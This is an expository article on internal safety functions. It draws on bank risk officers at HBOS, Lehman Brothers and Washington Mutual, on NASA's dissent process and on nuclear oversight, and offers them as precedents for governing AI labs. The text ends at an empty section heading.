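# Internal safety functions in banking, spaceflight and nuclear power as precedents for AI labs

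## What an internal safety function is

An internal safety function consists of the people inside an organisation whose job is to assess danger and advise on, or decide, whether work may go ahead. Banks, space agencies and nuclear operators have decades of experience, some of it disastrous, in organising this job. Companies that develop advanced artificial intelligence (AI) now employ such people too.

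The same decision comes up in all of these fields. Managers have set a launch date for a rocket, a new kind of loan or an AI model, and a specialist who has looked at the evidence objects. The specialist may be wrong, and a delay costs money either way. Someone must decide whether to go ahead, often before anyone can settle the technical dispute.

At that point the specialist can object, but any other options depend on arrangements the organisation made earlier. Formal authority is power written into rules, such as a right to stop a launch or to address the board. Informal influence is the ability to change decisions through trust, expertise or useful work. A respected engineer with no formal authority may still delay a launch with one phone call, and an officer who has a veto may never dare to use it.

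The strongest kind of formal authority is stop authority, a written power to halt or delay an activity until someone resolves a safety concern. It need not include a power to approve. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Corporate governance* (2026), a set of international guidelines for banks, gives a reason to separate the two powers. A bank's chief risk officer (CRO), the executive who heads its risk oversight, may sit on the committee that approves loans, but a CRO who has voted for a loan is badly placed to criticise it later. Some banks have therefore let the CRO veto loans but not vote for them.

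NASA's governance handbook (2020) gives staff a weaker right. Anyone who thinks an important decision is against the agency's interests can file a formal dissent and take it up level by level to the Administrator, who heads the agency. The rules guarantee a hearing, but the managers who hear the appeal still make the decision.

A function's reporting line is the person or body that it answers to, which sets its pay and can dismiss its head. An engineer whose salary depends on the launch manager takes a personal risk by opposing the launch. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision therefore wants the board, or its risk committee, to approve the chief risk officer's pay, budget, appointment and dismissal. Reporting lines also affect how far up the organization a warning gets. NASA's *Dissenting Opinion Process*, an older set of slides, acknowledges notable cases in which dissenting views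 did not reach decision makers at the right level.

### The three lines model

Many large organisations use the three lines model to describe who does what about risk. The first line takes risks, the second oversees them, and the third, made up of auditors, checks the other two for the board. The model's origins are unclear. Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, dates it to the late 1990s or early 2000s and mentions theories that trace it to the military, sport and quality control. It became popular after the financial crisis of 2007–08, when bank regulators began to recommend it.

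The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) publishes the best-known version, the Three Lines Model. People in the first line do the work that creates the risk and remain responsible for managing it. Second-line specialists help, monitor and challenge them. The third line, internal audit, examines the other two and answers to the board. Auditors don't take part in management decisions, so that they never have to audit their own. The lines are roles rather than departments, and one team may have both first-line and second-line duties. The IIA replaced its paper on the model with a new statement in July 2026, but Mims (2026) reports in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* that the core structure is unchanged.

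In a bank that lends to property developers, the lending staff and their managers are the first line. They choose the borrowers and are responsible for the risk. The risk management function, in the second line, adds up the whole bank's exposure to property and can challenge a loan that would take the bank past its limits. Internal auditors later check whether the lenders kept to the limits and whether the risk staff noticed any breaches.

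At a reactor, the operating crew and the plant's managers are the first line, and safety engineers who advise them and question their plans do second-line work. Independent oversight teams are harder to place. TEPCO, the Japanese utility that runs Fukushima Daiichi, set up a Nuclear Safety Oversight Office in 2013, two years after the accident there. Takashi Sato, a former head of the office, explains in *TEPCO strengthens its independent nuclear safety oversight*, from the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), that it oversees the decommissioning of two plants and the restart of a third, Kashiwazaki Kariwa. According to WANO's *Independent Oversight*, a guideline for operators, these teams inform leaders at every level from the plant to the board, so they serve managers, as a second line does, and directors, as a third line does. The IIA recognises that some organisations count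 oversight and inspection as third-line roles even where they sit outside internal audit.

Schuett proposes that an AI company's first line should be its research leads, the senior researchers in charge of individual projects, with executives such as the chief technology officer above them. A risk management team under a chief risk officer would form the second line, together with legal and compliance staff. Internal audit would form the third, and might commission outside experts to attack an AI model before its release to see whether the first two lines had missed anything. In 2022 Schuett found no public sign that any large technology company or AI research lab had adopted the three-lines model, and the labs usually had neither a risk management team nor an internal audit team. They had safety, policy and governance teams, but these rarely thought of themselves as responsible for managing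 risk.

The standard texts differ, though less than their wording suggests, on how independent the second line can be. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision counts risk management among the functions whose responsibility is independent of management. The IIA holds that second-line staff are never fully independent of management, whatever their reporting line, because their advice and challenge are part of how management decides. In its guidelines, the Basel Committee mainly asks for distance from the business units. Risk staff should bring in no revenue, and the CRO, who is still a senior manager, should run no business line. The IIA's point still matters for boards, because a board that hears about danger only from the second line is relying on people who helped to shape the decisions in question.

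Many organisations use the model, but there is very little evidence that it works. Schuett cites a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, in which 75 per cent of those who knew the model said their organisation followed it. Among 415 heads of audit in Austria, Germany and Switzerland in 2021, the share was 88 per cent, and 96 per cent in financial institutions. Yet Schuett found no high-quality study of whether the model reduces risk. The existing research covers only internal audit. In one survey of 37 multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a larger fall in risk than managers of unaudited ones, but the sample was small and the result reflects only managers' perceptions.

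Schuett also reviews critics' more specific complaints. Second-line staff who work close to profit-seekers may adopt their appetite for risk. They may also lack the skill to challenge the first line, or fail to realise that it chooses what they see. When several groups share responsibility for catching a problem, each may assume that another has caught it. Schuett answers that these are faults in how firms apply the model, and that a company should ask how to implement it well. That is reasonable advice, but it means that having three lines on an organisation chart is almost no evidence that a company is safe.

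### Ceremonial functions

*Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), by the Stanford sociologists Meyer and Rowan, offers a general explanation for why so many organisations adopt a structure without evidence that it works. It argues that organisations create many of their departments and procedures to match what laws, professions and public opinion have defined as a proper organisation, because doing so brings them legitimacy, money and a better chance of survival. The usual theory was that organisations create these structures to coordinate their work. Meyer and Rowan called such shared expectations myths, meaning that people take them for granted without checking their results, not that they are false.

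Safety was one of their examples. Once society expects organisations to care about safety, an organisation needs safety rules and a safety department to avoid being accused of negligence. A No Smoking sign gives this protection whether or not anyone enforces it. Their remarks on economic forecasts apply equally to risk assessments. Even if nobody in the firm reads or believes the analysis, it reassures investors beforehand, and if the plan fails, managers can cite it as proof that they acted prudently.

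In an organisation with structures of this sort, the rules that impress outsiders often get in the way of the work. Meyer and Rowan called the usual solution decoupling, in which the organisation keeps the formal structure but carries on the work separately. In their account, managers delegate activities to professionals and stop supervising them closely. Goals become vague and information about results becomes scarce, as when hospitals avoid studying their own cure rates. Inspections continue, but as rituals. People assume one another's good faith and overlook discrepancies. Outsiders do the same, since boards of trustees, accrediting bodies and government agencies also find it easier to accept credentials at face value than to inspect.

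A ceremonial function is one that exists on paper and satisfies outsiders but does not change decisions, even if it has substantial formal authority. The specialist in the launch example might have a written veto, a seat at the meeting and a direct line to the board, but the function is still ceremonial if the launch would go ahead on the same day whatever the specialist found.

Safety functions seem especially prone to this. Meyer and Rowan placed organisations on a continuum. At one end are producers whose output customers can easily judge, and who must therefore be efficient to survive. At the other are organisations such as schools, whose output is hard to judge and whose survival depends more on looking right. A safety function's main output is the accidents it prevents, which nobody can count. A year without accidents could mean that the function is good, or that it is useless and the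 organisation was lucky.

The theory is a limited guide to any particular safety department. The 1977 article is an argument from examples, many of them in schools and hospitals, and it ends with proposals for studies that might test its claims. Meyer and Rowan also did not treat ceremony as fraud. They took no position on whether decoupled organisations serve society well overall, and they noted that people who publicly commit themselves to a structure often try hard behind the scenes to make things work. A safety department that a company created for show may hire people who take the job seriously, and they may gain informal influence that nobody planned.

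### Who does the job, and what each can lose

In a bank, the risk management function does this job under the chief risk officer. Its staff identify and measure the bank's risks, monitor them against limits approved by the board, and challenge decisions that would add too much risk. Financial losses fall first on the bank's shareholders and then perhaps on its depositors, and the failure of a large bank can hurt the whole economy. Some banks dismissed or sidelined risk officers who gave warnings before the 2008 financial crisis.

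At NASA, the internal safety function belongs to the technical authority, a chain of engineering, safety and medical officials that *Technical Authority and Formal Dissent* (Hyde, Trenkle and Leitner, 2023) describes as parallel to a programme's own chain of command. These officials get their authority from the Administrator, and their funding does not come from the programmes they monitor, but the programme manager remains responsible for a safe and successful mission. The risk is losing a crew, as NASA did in 1986 when the shuttle Challenger broke apart the morning after a teleconference in which managers overrode engineers' objections.

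A nuclear plant has staff who advise on safety and others who challenge the operator's decisions from a more independent position. *Nuclear Safety Advice and Independent Challenge* (2023), a guide for inspectors at Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, covers both roles. The British industry's Safety Directors' Forum has written a handbook for the challengers, *Independent Oversight* (2025). An accident can destroy the operator's reactor and also leave its neighbours unable to use their land, which is perhaps why the industry does not leave safety to the operator alone. An advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) considers a strong regulator and strong outside stakeholders equally necessary, and regulators can enforce rules on the independence of a plant's internal checkers.

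AI companies divide safety work among safety researchers, people who test models for dangerous abilities, and officials who oversee the company's frontier safety framework, its published policy on which model capabilities require which safeguards. Anthropic calls this official the Responsible Scaling Officer. OpenAI also has a Safety and Security Committee, part of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can halt a model's release. The distinctive danger for an AI company is losing control of a model, so that its staff can no longer correct it, restrict it or shut it down.

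### Five design choices

Anyone who sets up an internal safety function, or has to judge one, faces five choices.

1. **Standing.** How senior is the head of the function, whom does that person answer to, and who can dismiss them? Banks have the longest record on this, from before and after 2008.

2. **Burden of proof.** This is the rule that says whether people must show safety or danger before a decision to proceed. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision wants a bank to delay a new product until it can manage the risks, which puts the burden on those who want the launch. NASA requires a formal dissent to rest on a clear rationale and not on vague opposition, so a dissenter carries some of the burden too. The Challenger teleconference turned on this choice.

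3. **A separate chain of authority.** Specialists can report to the managers whose work they assess, or to a hierarchy of their own. NASA has tried to build the second arrangement since Challenger. Separation protects the objector, but it can also cut specialists off from the daily work in which problems first appear.

4. **Legal backing.** A company can rewrite its own safety policy when the policy becomes inconvenient. It cannot rewrite a law or a condition of its licence, and nuclear power has relied most heavily on that difference.

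5. **A test of whether it all works.** If Meyer and Rowan are right, an organisation with a ceremonial function will tend to avoid the inspections that would expose it, and outsiders will often let it. Titles, charters and reporting lines are therefore poor evidence by themselves. A better place to look is the record of decisions, and in particular whether an objection has ever delayed something that the organisation badly wanted to do.

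## Giving the risk officer standing: banks before 2008

HBOS, Lehman Brothers and Washington Mutual all failed in September and October 2008. Each had a risk department, and each had earlier parted with a senior risk officer who resisted what management wanted. Evidence from official inquiries into the three banks shows that each officer lacked at least one of four things: access to the board, control over the bank's risk limits, protection from dismissal, and a successor who knew risk management.

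### Paul Moore at HBOS

The mortgage lender Halifax and Bank of Scotland merged in 2001 to form HBOS. Paul Moore, a barrister, joined the bank in 2002. According to the journalist Ian Fraser, he had been a partner at the accountancy firm KPMG. Moore ran group regulatory risk, the team that checked whether HBOS was keeping to its regulator's rules. In 2009 he described his warnings in written evidence to the House of Commons Treasury Committee. StrategicRISK's *A senior risk officer warned that the bank was moving too fast* prints extracts in which Moore said he had known that HBOS was growing too fast, that its culture discouraged challenge, and that the bank endangered its customers and financial stability. He had told the board to slow down. The Herald reports that he had also presented research to the board and its audit committee before he lost his job in late 2004.

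Moore therefore reached the top of the bank, but the bank continued its strategy of rapid growth. In December 2004, the month he left, the Financial Services Authority (FSA), then Britain's bank regulator, found that the central risk department still lacked influence over the business, according to Compliance Monitor's *Right man for the job*.

James Crosby, the chief executive of HBOS, said Moore left because his job had become redundant. Moore said Crosby had fired him, and that the job could not have been redundant because the regulator required every bank to have someone in that role.

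What happened to the risk department afterwards is less disputed. The main source is *The failure of HBOS plc* (2015), a report by the FCA and PRA, the two regulators that replaced the FSA. In January 2005 HBOS appointed Ms Dawson, whose background was in sales, as its first group risk director. Moore and Angela Smith, the head of financial and operational risk, had challenged the choice. Smith left later that year. Mike Ellis, the executive previously responsible for risk, had already retired, so by the end of 2005 the bank had lost its three most senior and best-qualified risk staff. Dawson moved to a bigger job after about a year. Her successor stayed for 18 months, and neither he nor the man who followed him had a background in risk.

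The FCA and PRA did not blame these people individually. All three were well regarded in the bank. The regulators accepted in their report that a risk director need not be expert in every kind of risk if the staff below have the skills, but at HBOS the experienced staff had left too.

The job also carried little formal authority. Dawson told a parliamentary inquiry that she had influence but that her department could not veto anything. The divisions had their own risk staff, but HBOS tied their pay to the division's results, so an officer who blocked a profitable loan might earn less. The chief executive answered for risk at board level, and neither Crosby nor his successor, Andy Hornby, had any experience of risk in a bank.

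HBOS used the three lines model, and the accounting firm PwC endorsed its framework in 2004, on condition that the central functions had "teeth". In 2006 internal auditors were reporting confusion about which line did what. Central risk staff found weak controls in the Australian business but could not get managers there to fix them. In late 2008 risk staff struggled to persuade senior managers, including the group risk director, that the Corporate Division should set aside more money for bad loans.

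Moore had access to the board but no protection from dismissal. After he left, nobody in the bank's top risk post had the background to press the same concerns.

### Madelyn Antoncic at Lehman Brothers

Lehman Brothers, a New York investment bank, filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008. Madelyn Antoncic, its chief risk officer until the previous year, had disagreed with the firm over how much risk it should allow itself to take.

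Anton Valukas, the court-appointed examiner in Lehman's bankruptcy, told the House Financial Services Committee (2010) that the firm set a firm-wide limit on its "risk appetite", the amount it could expect to lose and still make a minimal profit, and compared its exposure with that limit every day. Lehman raised the limit from $2.3 billion for the 2006 financial year to $3.3 billion for 2007, then to $3.5 billion and, by December 2007, to $4.0 billion. This was an increase of nearly three-quarters in about a year, while the American mortgage market was deteriorating.

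Antoncic resisted an increase in Lehman's risk limits in 2007. In the third quarter of that year, Lehman replaced her with its chief financial officer, who had no experience of risk management, according to Financial Training Partners, a training company. This account is second-hand, and the timing does not prove that she was replaced because she resisted. The evidence on the limits is stronger. CNNMoney (2010) reported Valukas's finding that Lehman repeatedly exceeded its own limits, so the firm did not stay within even the higher ones. Financial Training Partners also says that until June 2008 the firm left some of its largest risks out of its daily risk calculation.

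Lehman's risk officer was also poorly placed in the hierarchy. In 2006 and 2007 the bank's risk function reported to the head of a business line. Valukas told the House Financial Services Committee that a proper risk function would have reported to senior management, the board and the regulators, and that American rules already required this independence.

Antoncic could cite a risk limit, which is more than many safety officers can do. But she did not control it, and managers who were close to the limit could raise it. A firm may have good reasons to raise a limit, such as having more capital. But if nobody outside the business has to agree, the limit does little more than record how much risk the managers have decided to take. Lehman then gave Antoncic's job to someone new to the field.

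### Ronald Cathcart at Washington Mutual

Ronald Cathcart had spent more than twenty years in bank risk management when he joined Washington Mutual (WaMu), an American savings bank, in December 2005. His written evidence to a Senate subcommittee, *Statement of Ronald J. Cathcart* (2010), is the most detailed of the three officers' accounts of how a company can sideline someone without changing the organisation chart.

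A year before he arrived, WaMu's senior managers had adopted the Higher Risk Lending Strategy, a move from fixed-rate mortgages to loans with higher margins. Some were subprime loans, for people who did not qualify for an ordinary mortgage. Others let borrowers pay less than the interest due and added the shortfall to the debt, which worked only while house prices kept rising. Carl Levin, the subcommittee's chairman, said WaMu made eight times as much from selling a subprime loan as from selling a traditional fixed-rate one, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Former WaMu risk officers say warnings were ignored*.

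For two years Cathcart had some success. He placed risk managers inside each of the four business units, capped lending in California, where the bank had too much of its lending, and tightened the criteria for subprime loans. New subprime lending fell in 2006, and the subprime portfolio never reached its planned size. But his department could only set controls, and the business units had to apply them. It had no power over how Long Beach Mortgage, WaMu's subprime lender, checked its borrowers, although he and the bank's auditors repeatedly reported that the lending controls were weak.

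In late 2007 his warnings became more urgent. Losses were growing at an unprecedented rate, and he feared that neither the board nor the regulator was seeing current estimates, so he told both. Meanwhile, managers stopped inviting him to meetings about the crisis, he no longer received board papers in advance, and senior management, which set the board's agenda, took him off it. In February 2008 he asked to see a director and said he could no longer do his job. Within several weeks the chairman dismissed him.

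The chairman, Kerry Killinger, was also the chief executive. KPBS (2010) reported that Cathcart described himself as "fully isolated" by January, and that his predecessor, James Vanasek, had also met resistance when he tried to curb risky lending. A clash of personalities is a less likely explanation when two successive officers had the same experience. Regulators seized the bank in September 2008.

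Killinger and WaMu's former president, Steve Rotella, gave a different account. PBS reported their testimony that the bank had been winding down parts of its mortgage business since 2005 to reduce its exposure. Cathcart's figures partly support them, since he also described a fall in subprime lending. But that reduction does not explain why the bank would exclude its risk officer from meetings about its losses.

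Cathcart had seniority, experience and, for a time, a regular slot at board meetings. He lost that slot because managers controlled the agenda. When he went around them to a director, he had no protection from the man he was complaining about.

### What the banks that lost less did differently

These three cases are all failures, so they cannot show whether the banks that survived treated their risk officers any better. The best early comparison is the Senior Supervisors Group's *Observations on Risk Management Practices during the Recent Market Turbulence* (2008). The group consisted of seven regulators from France, Germany, Switzerland, Britain and the United States. They sent a long questionnaire to eleven of the largest banks and securities firms, interviewed senior managers in November 2007, and compared the firms that had lost heavily by the end of that year with those that had not.

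Most of the losses came from securities built out of subprime mortgages. Some firms had kept large holdings of the slices that were supposed to be safest because other investors would absorb the first losses. Credit rating agencies gave these slices top ratings. The firms that did worse tended to accept the ratings and kept valuing the slices at or near full price while the underlying mortgages went bad. The firms that did better distrusted the ratings and had built their own expertise in valuing the loans. After the trouble started, they were also more likely to sell a small part of a holding to find out what it was worth.

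Firms also differed in how they shared information. At some, managers raised concerns with the chief executive and the chief risk officer as early as the summer of 2006, which gave those firms up to a year to sell or hedge while doing so was still inexpensive. At others, these discussions began only in 2007, when it was often too late. In some firms, bad news arrived late or distorted because it had to pass through several layers of management. In others, one business line knew that lending standards were slipping while another kept buying the loans. Some of the firms that avoided heavy losses used default rates from their consumer lending to decide how many mortgage securities their traders should hold.

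The Senior Supervisors Group's findings suggest that independence is not enough for a risk officer. The group reported that nobody had raised the independence of risk functions as a problem at the firms it visited. The firms differed in how much risk staff dealt with the people running the business, and those in greater difficulty had less of this contact. At firms that avoided significant losses, risk managers had independence and authority and also spent a good deal of time with senior business managers. The group thought it critical that a risk function have enough authority as well as independence.

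The study does not show that independence is unimportant. Much of the evidence came from senior managers, who were unlikely to complain that their own risk staff were insufficiently independent of them. Valukas later found that fault at Lehman. The sample was also small, and the regulators knew which firms had done well before they judged their practices. The study ended while HBOS, Lehman and WaMu were still open, before the worst of the crisis. When the group returned to the subject in 2009, it found that weaknesses in governance and incentives remained despite recent progress, according to the New York Fed's *Senior Supervisors Group Issues Report on Risk Management Practices* (2009).

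### Whether the officers could have saved their banks

It is doubtful that Moore had warned about the lending that sank HBOS, so a common account of the case is only partly right. In that account, Moore warned the bank, the bank fired him, and the danger he had described destroyed it. Kamakura, which sells risk-management software, summed it up by saying that management had "shot the messenger". Crosby, who by 2009 was deputy chairman of the FSA, resigned from that post in the uproar over Moore's evidence.

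That lending was mostly to companies. The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards' *Failure of HBOS linked to “colossal failure of senior management”* (2013) estimates that the losses of the Corporate, International and Treasury divisions would together have made the bank insolvent, whatever happened to its funding. The FCA and PRA likewise blamed poor control of corporate lending, careless expansion abroad and fragile funding. Moore's specific examples came from another part of the business. Property Week reported that, in further evidence to the Treasury Committee, he described a sales culture that pushed corporate bond funds and credit insurance on customers who did not understand them or did not need them.

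In 2009, when the outcome was already known, The Independent quoted him making the broader charge that a strategy to "grow assets at all costs" had caused the bank's downfall. Telling the board in 2004 to slow down was a real warning, but it fell well short of telling it that its commercial property loans would go bad.

Hornby and Lord Stevenson, HBOS's former chairman, denied Moore's claims before the Treasury Committee, according to Property Week. The bank could also cite an inquiry by KPMG, which found that Moore had not lost his job for being "excessively robust in the discharge of his functions", as quoted in Compliance Monitor. But KPMG was the bank's auditor, and Moore asked in the Sunday Herald why it was investigating complaints about its own client. His objection is strong, because a firm that depends on a client for work is badly placed to find that the client punished a whistleblower.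 Even if KPMG was right, its finding covered only the motive for one dismissal. The FSA in 2004, Dawson's evidence and the regulators in 2015 all support Moore's claim that the risk department was too weak.

Moore seems to have been right about how HBOS made decisions, but there is little sign that he foresaw which loans would ruin it. It is also unclear how much would have changed if he had stayed, because he was in charge of regulatory risk, not credit. Bright Law's *Case study* explains that the bank's central risk staff understood retail banking better than they understood the divisions that lost most of the money, and that executives in those divisions dominated the assessment of credit risk. A later risk director told investigators that his department had always challenged the retail side more effectively than the corporate side. To stop the corporate lending, HBOS would have needed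 people who understood it and had the authority to refuse it, and a rule against firing Moore would not have provided them.

The timing at WaMu raises a similar doubt. The bank began excluding Cathcart in late 2007, when it already held the loans and the market for selling them had shrunk. Excluding him may have deprived the board of accurate loss figures in the bank's last months, but it cannot explain why the bank made the loans. Cathcart himself wrote that even rigorous risk monitoring cannot make up for bad lending.

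The way these cases became known also makes them a biased sample. Parliaments do not hold hearings about risk officers whose warnings proved wrong, or about banks that dismissed a risk officer and prospered. Statistical studies that compare many banks are one way to avoid this bias, but they have their own difficulties.

### Culture or structure

Perhaps the officers' formal position was not the main problem. Soon after the crisis, Simon Ashby, a British specialist in risk management, confidentially interviewed 20 senior risk professionals, including chief risk officers, directors and consultants. He reported the findings in *The 2007-09 Financial Crisis* (Ashby, 2010), and a later journal version, *Risk Management and the Global Banking Crisis* (Ashby, 2011), gives the counts. Nineteen of the 20 mentioned cultural or human weaknesses such as greed, short-termism and the habit of copying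 competitors. Sixteen mentioned poor communication of risk. Eighteen brought up pay, and 17 of those blamed the design of bonuses rather than their size.

Ashby concluded that the three most important causes were culture, communication and the rules on how much capital banks must hold. He recommended changing how institutions behave rather than adding new regulation. His interviewees distinguished between institutions obsessed with sales and market share and cautious ones that took a long view. One chief risk officer described a firm that heavily penalised staff who challenged the prevailing opinion.

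The interviews support "culture over structure" less strongly than that summary suggests. Communication depends partly on structure, since somebody decides who sends reports to whom. A consultant told Ashby that risk reports get diluted at every level on the way up, until the board receives something that will upset nobody. A direct line from the risk function to independent directors would remove some of those levels. Culture also depends partly on pay and promotion, which a company designs. HBOS was shaping its divisional risk officers' behaviour when it linked their pay to the profits of the people they were checking.

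The sample also has limits. Eleven of the 20 worked for insurers or for groups that combined banking and insurance, and all were speaking in July and August 2009, when everyone knew which institutions had failed. Risk professionals also have an interest in blaming boards, but many of them blamed their own profession too, which makes their account more credible. They said that risk departments sat in ivory towers, hid behind regulations or wrote reports that nobody could use. One head of risk arrived to find a 76-page report in tiny type, which got the board's attention only after it was cut first to 12 pages and then to three.

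The interviewees wanted chief risk officers to have higher status but did not ask for them to have a veto. A finance director thought a company must listen to its risk officer and understand the concern, but that the board should still decide. Another interviewee compared the risk manager to a football referee, who stays out of the play but can halt it when the ball leaves the pitch, and thought real risk managers showed too few red and yellow cards. A referee has much more power than the adviser the finance director described, so even this small group had not agreed on what a risk officer should be able to stop.

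### Who appoints, pays and removes the head of the function

The designer of a safety function cannot order a company to have a good culture, but can decide who appoints the function's head, sets their pay and can dismiss them. Under current guidelines, which came largely out of the financial crisis, a bank's board or its risk committee should make these decisions. The three cases suggest some details that such a rule needs.

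**Appointment.** There is a reasonable argument for letting the chief executive choose the risk officer, who needs the trust of the people running the business. The Senior Supervisors Group found that close contact between risk officers and these managers was associated with smaller losses. But the chief executive may pick someone agreeable, or treat the post as a stage in a general manager's career, as HBOS seems to have done. An officer who expects to return to the business in a year has reason not to make enemies there. As a workable compromise, the chief executive could propose a candidate and independent directors could approve or reject the choice, with a minimum term and a written requirement for relevant experience.

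It is harder to decide how much specialist experience a risk officer needs. Several of Ashby's interviewees wanted risk officers who had run a business and knew how difficult it is to make a profit, because managers would take them more seriously. The HBOS investigation allows for a generalist at the top if specialists remain underneath. A board that appoints a generalist should therefore check which specialists are still in the department, and treat the departure of two or three senior ones in a year as a warning about the risk function itself.

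Nobody's pay should depend on the results of the activity they check. This rule has to cover junior staff inside the business units as well as the head of the function, because the junior staff see problems first. There are good reasons to place risk staff in divisions, as WaMu and HBOS both did, but at HBOS the pay arrangements compromised those staff. The rule also matters for the directors who supervise the risk officer. HBOS paid its chairman partly through performance-related incentives, and its annual report acknowledged that he was no longer independent. Cutting the link to profits should not mean paying safety staff poorly, since an officer who earns far less than the managers being checked will find it harder to hire good people and to get those managers to listen.

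**Removal.** Formal dismissal is only one way to get rid of a risk officer. HBOS said it had abolished a job, Lehman put somebody else in the post, and WaMu kept Cathcart in his post for months but cut off his access to papers and meetings. If only dismissal needs the board's consent, managers can get the same result by reorganising the department. The consent requirement should therefore also cover abolishing the post, changing its reporting line and withdrawing its access to information.

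Who on the board gives consent also matters. At WaMu one man was both chairman and chief executive, so requiring the chairman's approval would not have protected the officer. Directors who do not run the company should make the decision, after hearing from the officer in private. Regular private meetings are better still, because an officer who has to request a special one, as Cathcart did, reveals a conflict with management by asking. The officer should also be able to put an item on the board's agenda without anyone's permission.

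Strong protection can make it hard to remove risk officers who are bad at the job, and Ashby's interviewees had met a few. A company must be able to replace them, and the rule is meant only to keep that decision from managers whose plans the officer opposes. Directors should also record the reasons for any departure and give them to the regulator, if there is one. Otherwise outsiders have to choose between two accounts of why someone left, as they still do with Moore and have had to do with some departures from OpenAI.

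None of this helps if the directors don't act on what they hear. Moore spoke to his board, and Cathcart spoke to a director and to his regulator. The FSA had identified several of the risks that later brought down HBOS but failed to act on them effectively. Anyone who gives the safety officer a route to the board therefore has to check whether any director understands the subject well enough to question the chief executive about it. A further condition, drawn from Lehman, is that nobody should raise a limit without the officer's agreement or a recorded vote of the independent directors to override the officer's objection.

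## Checking whether stronger risk officers make banks safer

Several teams have compared many banks, mostly in the United States, to find out whether a strong risk officer usually makes a bank safer. Their results seem to conflict. Banks with powerful risk officers and attentive directors lost less in 2008. But banks that had a risk officer in name were no safer than the rest, and in one study they held more of the riskiest derivatives.

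### An index of strength

The best-known measure comes from Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, which the Journal of Finance published the following year. They read the annual reports and regulatory filings of 72 listed American bank holding companies, the parent companies of banks. Together these held 78 per cent of the assets of the American banking system at the end of 2007. Ellul and Yerramilli gave each one a score for each year from 1994 to 2009, using six facts:

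- whether the bank had a CRO or someone equivalent
- whether the CRO was an executive officer
- whether the CRO was among the five highest-paid executives
- the CRO's pay, leaving out shares and options, as a proportion of the chief executive's total pay
- whether at least one independent director on the committee that oversaw risk had worked in banking or finance
- whether that committee met more often than the average for all the banks that year

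The ratio of the risk officer's pay to the chief executive's is a rough measure of the risk officer's power. A company can give someone a senior title without giving them influence, but if it pays its risk officer almost as much as its chief executive, it probably listens to that person.

Two invented banks, Alder and Birch, show how the index separates companies that look alike on an organisation chart. Each has a CRO and pays its chief executive $3 million.

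| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Has a CRO | Yes | Yes |
| CRO is an executive officer | Yes | No |
| CRO is among the five highest paid | Yes | No |
| CRO's pay relative to the chief executive's | 40% | 19% |
| Risk committee has an independent director with financial experience | Yes | No |
| Committee meetings in the year (average about 5) | 9 | 4 |

Birch has a chief risk officer and a committee that oversees risk, but it scores far below Alder. Its 19 per cent pay ratio is an estimate. American companies have to publish pay only for their five best-paid executives, so for a chief risk officer outside that group, Ellul and Yerramilli took the ratio for the fifth-highest earner and subtracted one percentage point. They then combined the six facts using a statistical technique that sets the weights according to how the facts vary together, so they did not have to choose the weights themselves.

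Birch was the more typical bank. Across all banks and years, about 81 per cent had a CRO, but only 40 per cent had one who was an executive officer and 21 per cent had one among the top five earners. In roughly 70 per cent of cases, no independent director on the committee had any financial experience.

Ellul and Yerramilli measured danger mainly by tail risk, the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5 per cent of trading days in a year (about a dozen days). Banks that scored well on the index in 2005 and 2006 had lower tail risk, fewer bad loans and higher profits in 2007 and 2008. An increase of one standard deviation in the index, roughly the gap between an average bank and one that scores higher than five-sixths of its peers, went with tail risk about 11 per cent lower in those two years. Over the whole period from 1995 to 2010, tail risk was 5 per cent lower when they compared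 different banks and 13 per cent lower when they compared each bank with itself in other years. Even the larger estimate is modest, since it would reduce the average bank's tail risk from 4.7 per cent to about 4.1 per cent.

The effect on profits in the crisis looks much bigger. The same increase in the index was associated with a return on assets 89 per cent above the average for those years. Ellul and Yerramilli warn against relying on the size of that figure, because it comes from a simple comparison between banks that may have differed in other ways.

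Ellul and Yerramilli also separated the officer's power from the quality of the directors' oversight. During the crisis, the chief risk officer's relative pay was associated mainly with higher profits, while having a committee with some financial experience that met often was associated mainly with lower tail risk, fewer bad loans and better share returns. A company that appoints a powerful safety officer but has an inattentive board may therefore miss much of the benefit. However, when Ellul and Yerramilli compared each bank with itself over time, only the full index had a statistically significant link with tail risk, and neither part did on its own.

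### Whom the officer reports to

Ellul and Yerramilli's index leaves out the risk officer's reporting line, which Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) examined directly in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*. They compared how American banks were organised in 2006 with the banks' share returns from July 2007 to December 2008, when the average bank in their sample lost 38 per cent of its value.

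In the full sample of 372 banks, neither having a CRO on the executive board nor having a dedicated risk committee made a detectable difference. Aebi and colleagues could establish reporting lines for only 85 banks, mostly larger ones. After they allowed for size, capital and other differences, banks whose CRO reported directly to the board returned about 24 percentage points more than other banks over the 18 months. Banks whose CRO reported to the chief executive returned about 28 points less. The results for return on equity, a measure of profit, were similar in direction.

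These differences are very large, but they depend on very few banks. Seven of the 85 had a CRO who reported to the board, and six had one who reported to the chief executive. A couple of unusual banks in either group could have changed the result a great deal. The direction is plausible, since a chief executive who wants growth may soften a warning before it reaches the directors, but the 24-point difference is not a reliable estimate of how much the reporting line matters.

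All six CROs who reported to the chief executive sat on the executive board, as did five of the seven who reported to the directors. A seat on that board therefore doesn't guarantee independence from the chief executive.

Among the 85 banks, having a risk committee was associated with returns about 31 points lower, but each committee meeting per year was associated with returns about 5 points higher. On these estimates, a committee had to meet six or seven times a year before its bank did as well as a bank without one. The sample is again small, but one would expect this pattern if some banks had set up committees for show.

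The two studies seem to disagree about directors' expertise. Aebi and colleagues found that banks with more former bankers and insurers on the board did no better in the crisis, and did worse in some of the calculations. Ellul and Yerramilli rate a bank higher in their index if its risk committee has financial experience. Both could be right, because one director who understands the loans can question the chief executive about them, while a board full of bankers may be as eager as the chief executive to make more.

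Aebi and colleagues concluded that the CRO and the chief executive should ideally be equals who both report to the board. They added that this might reduce returns in ordinary years. A board that judges its risk officer by annual results will therefore be most tempted to weaken the role just before a crisis.

### When a risk officer goes with more risk

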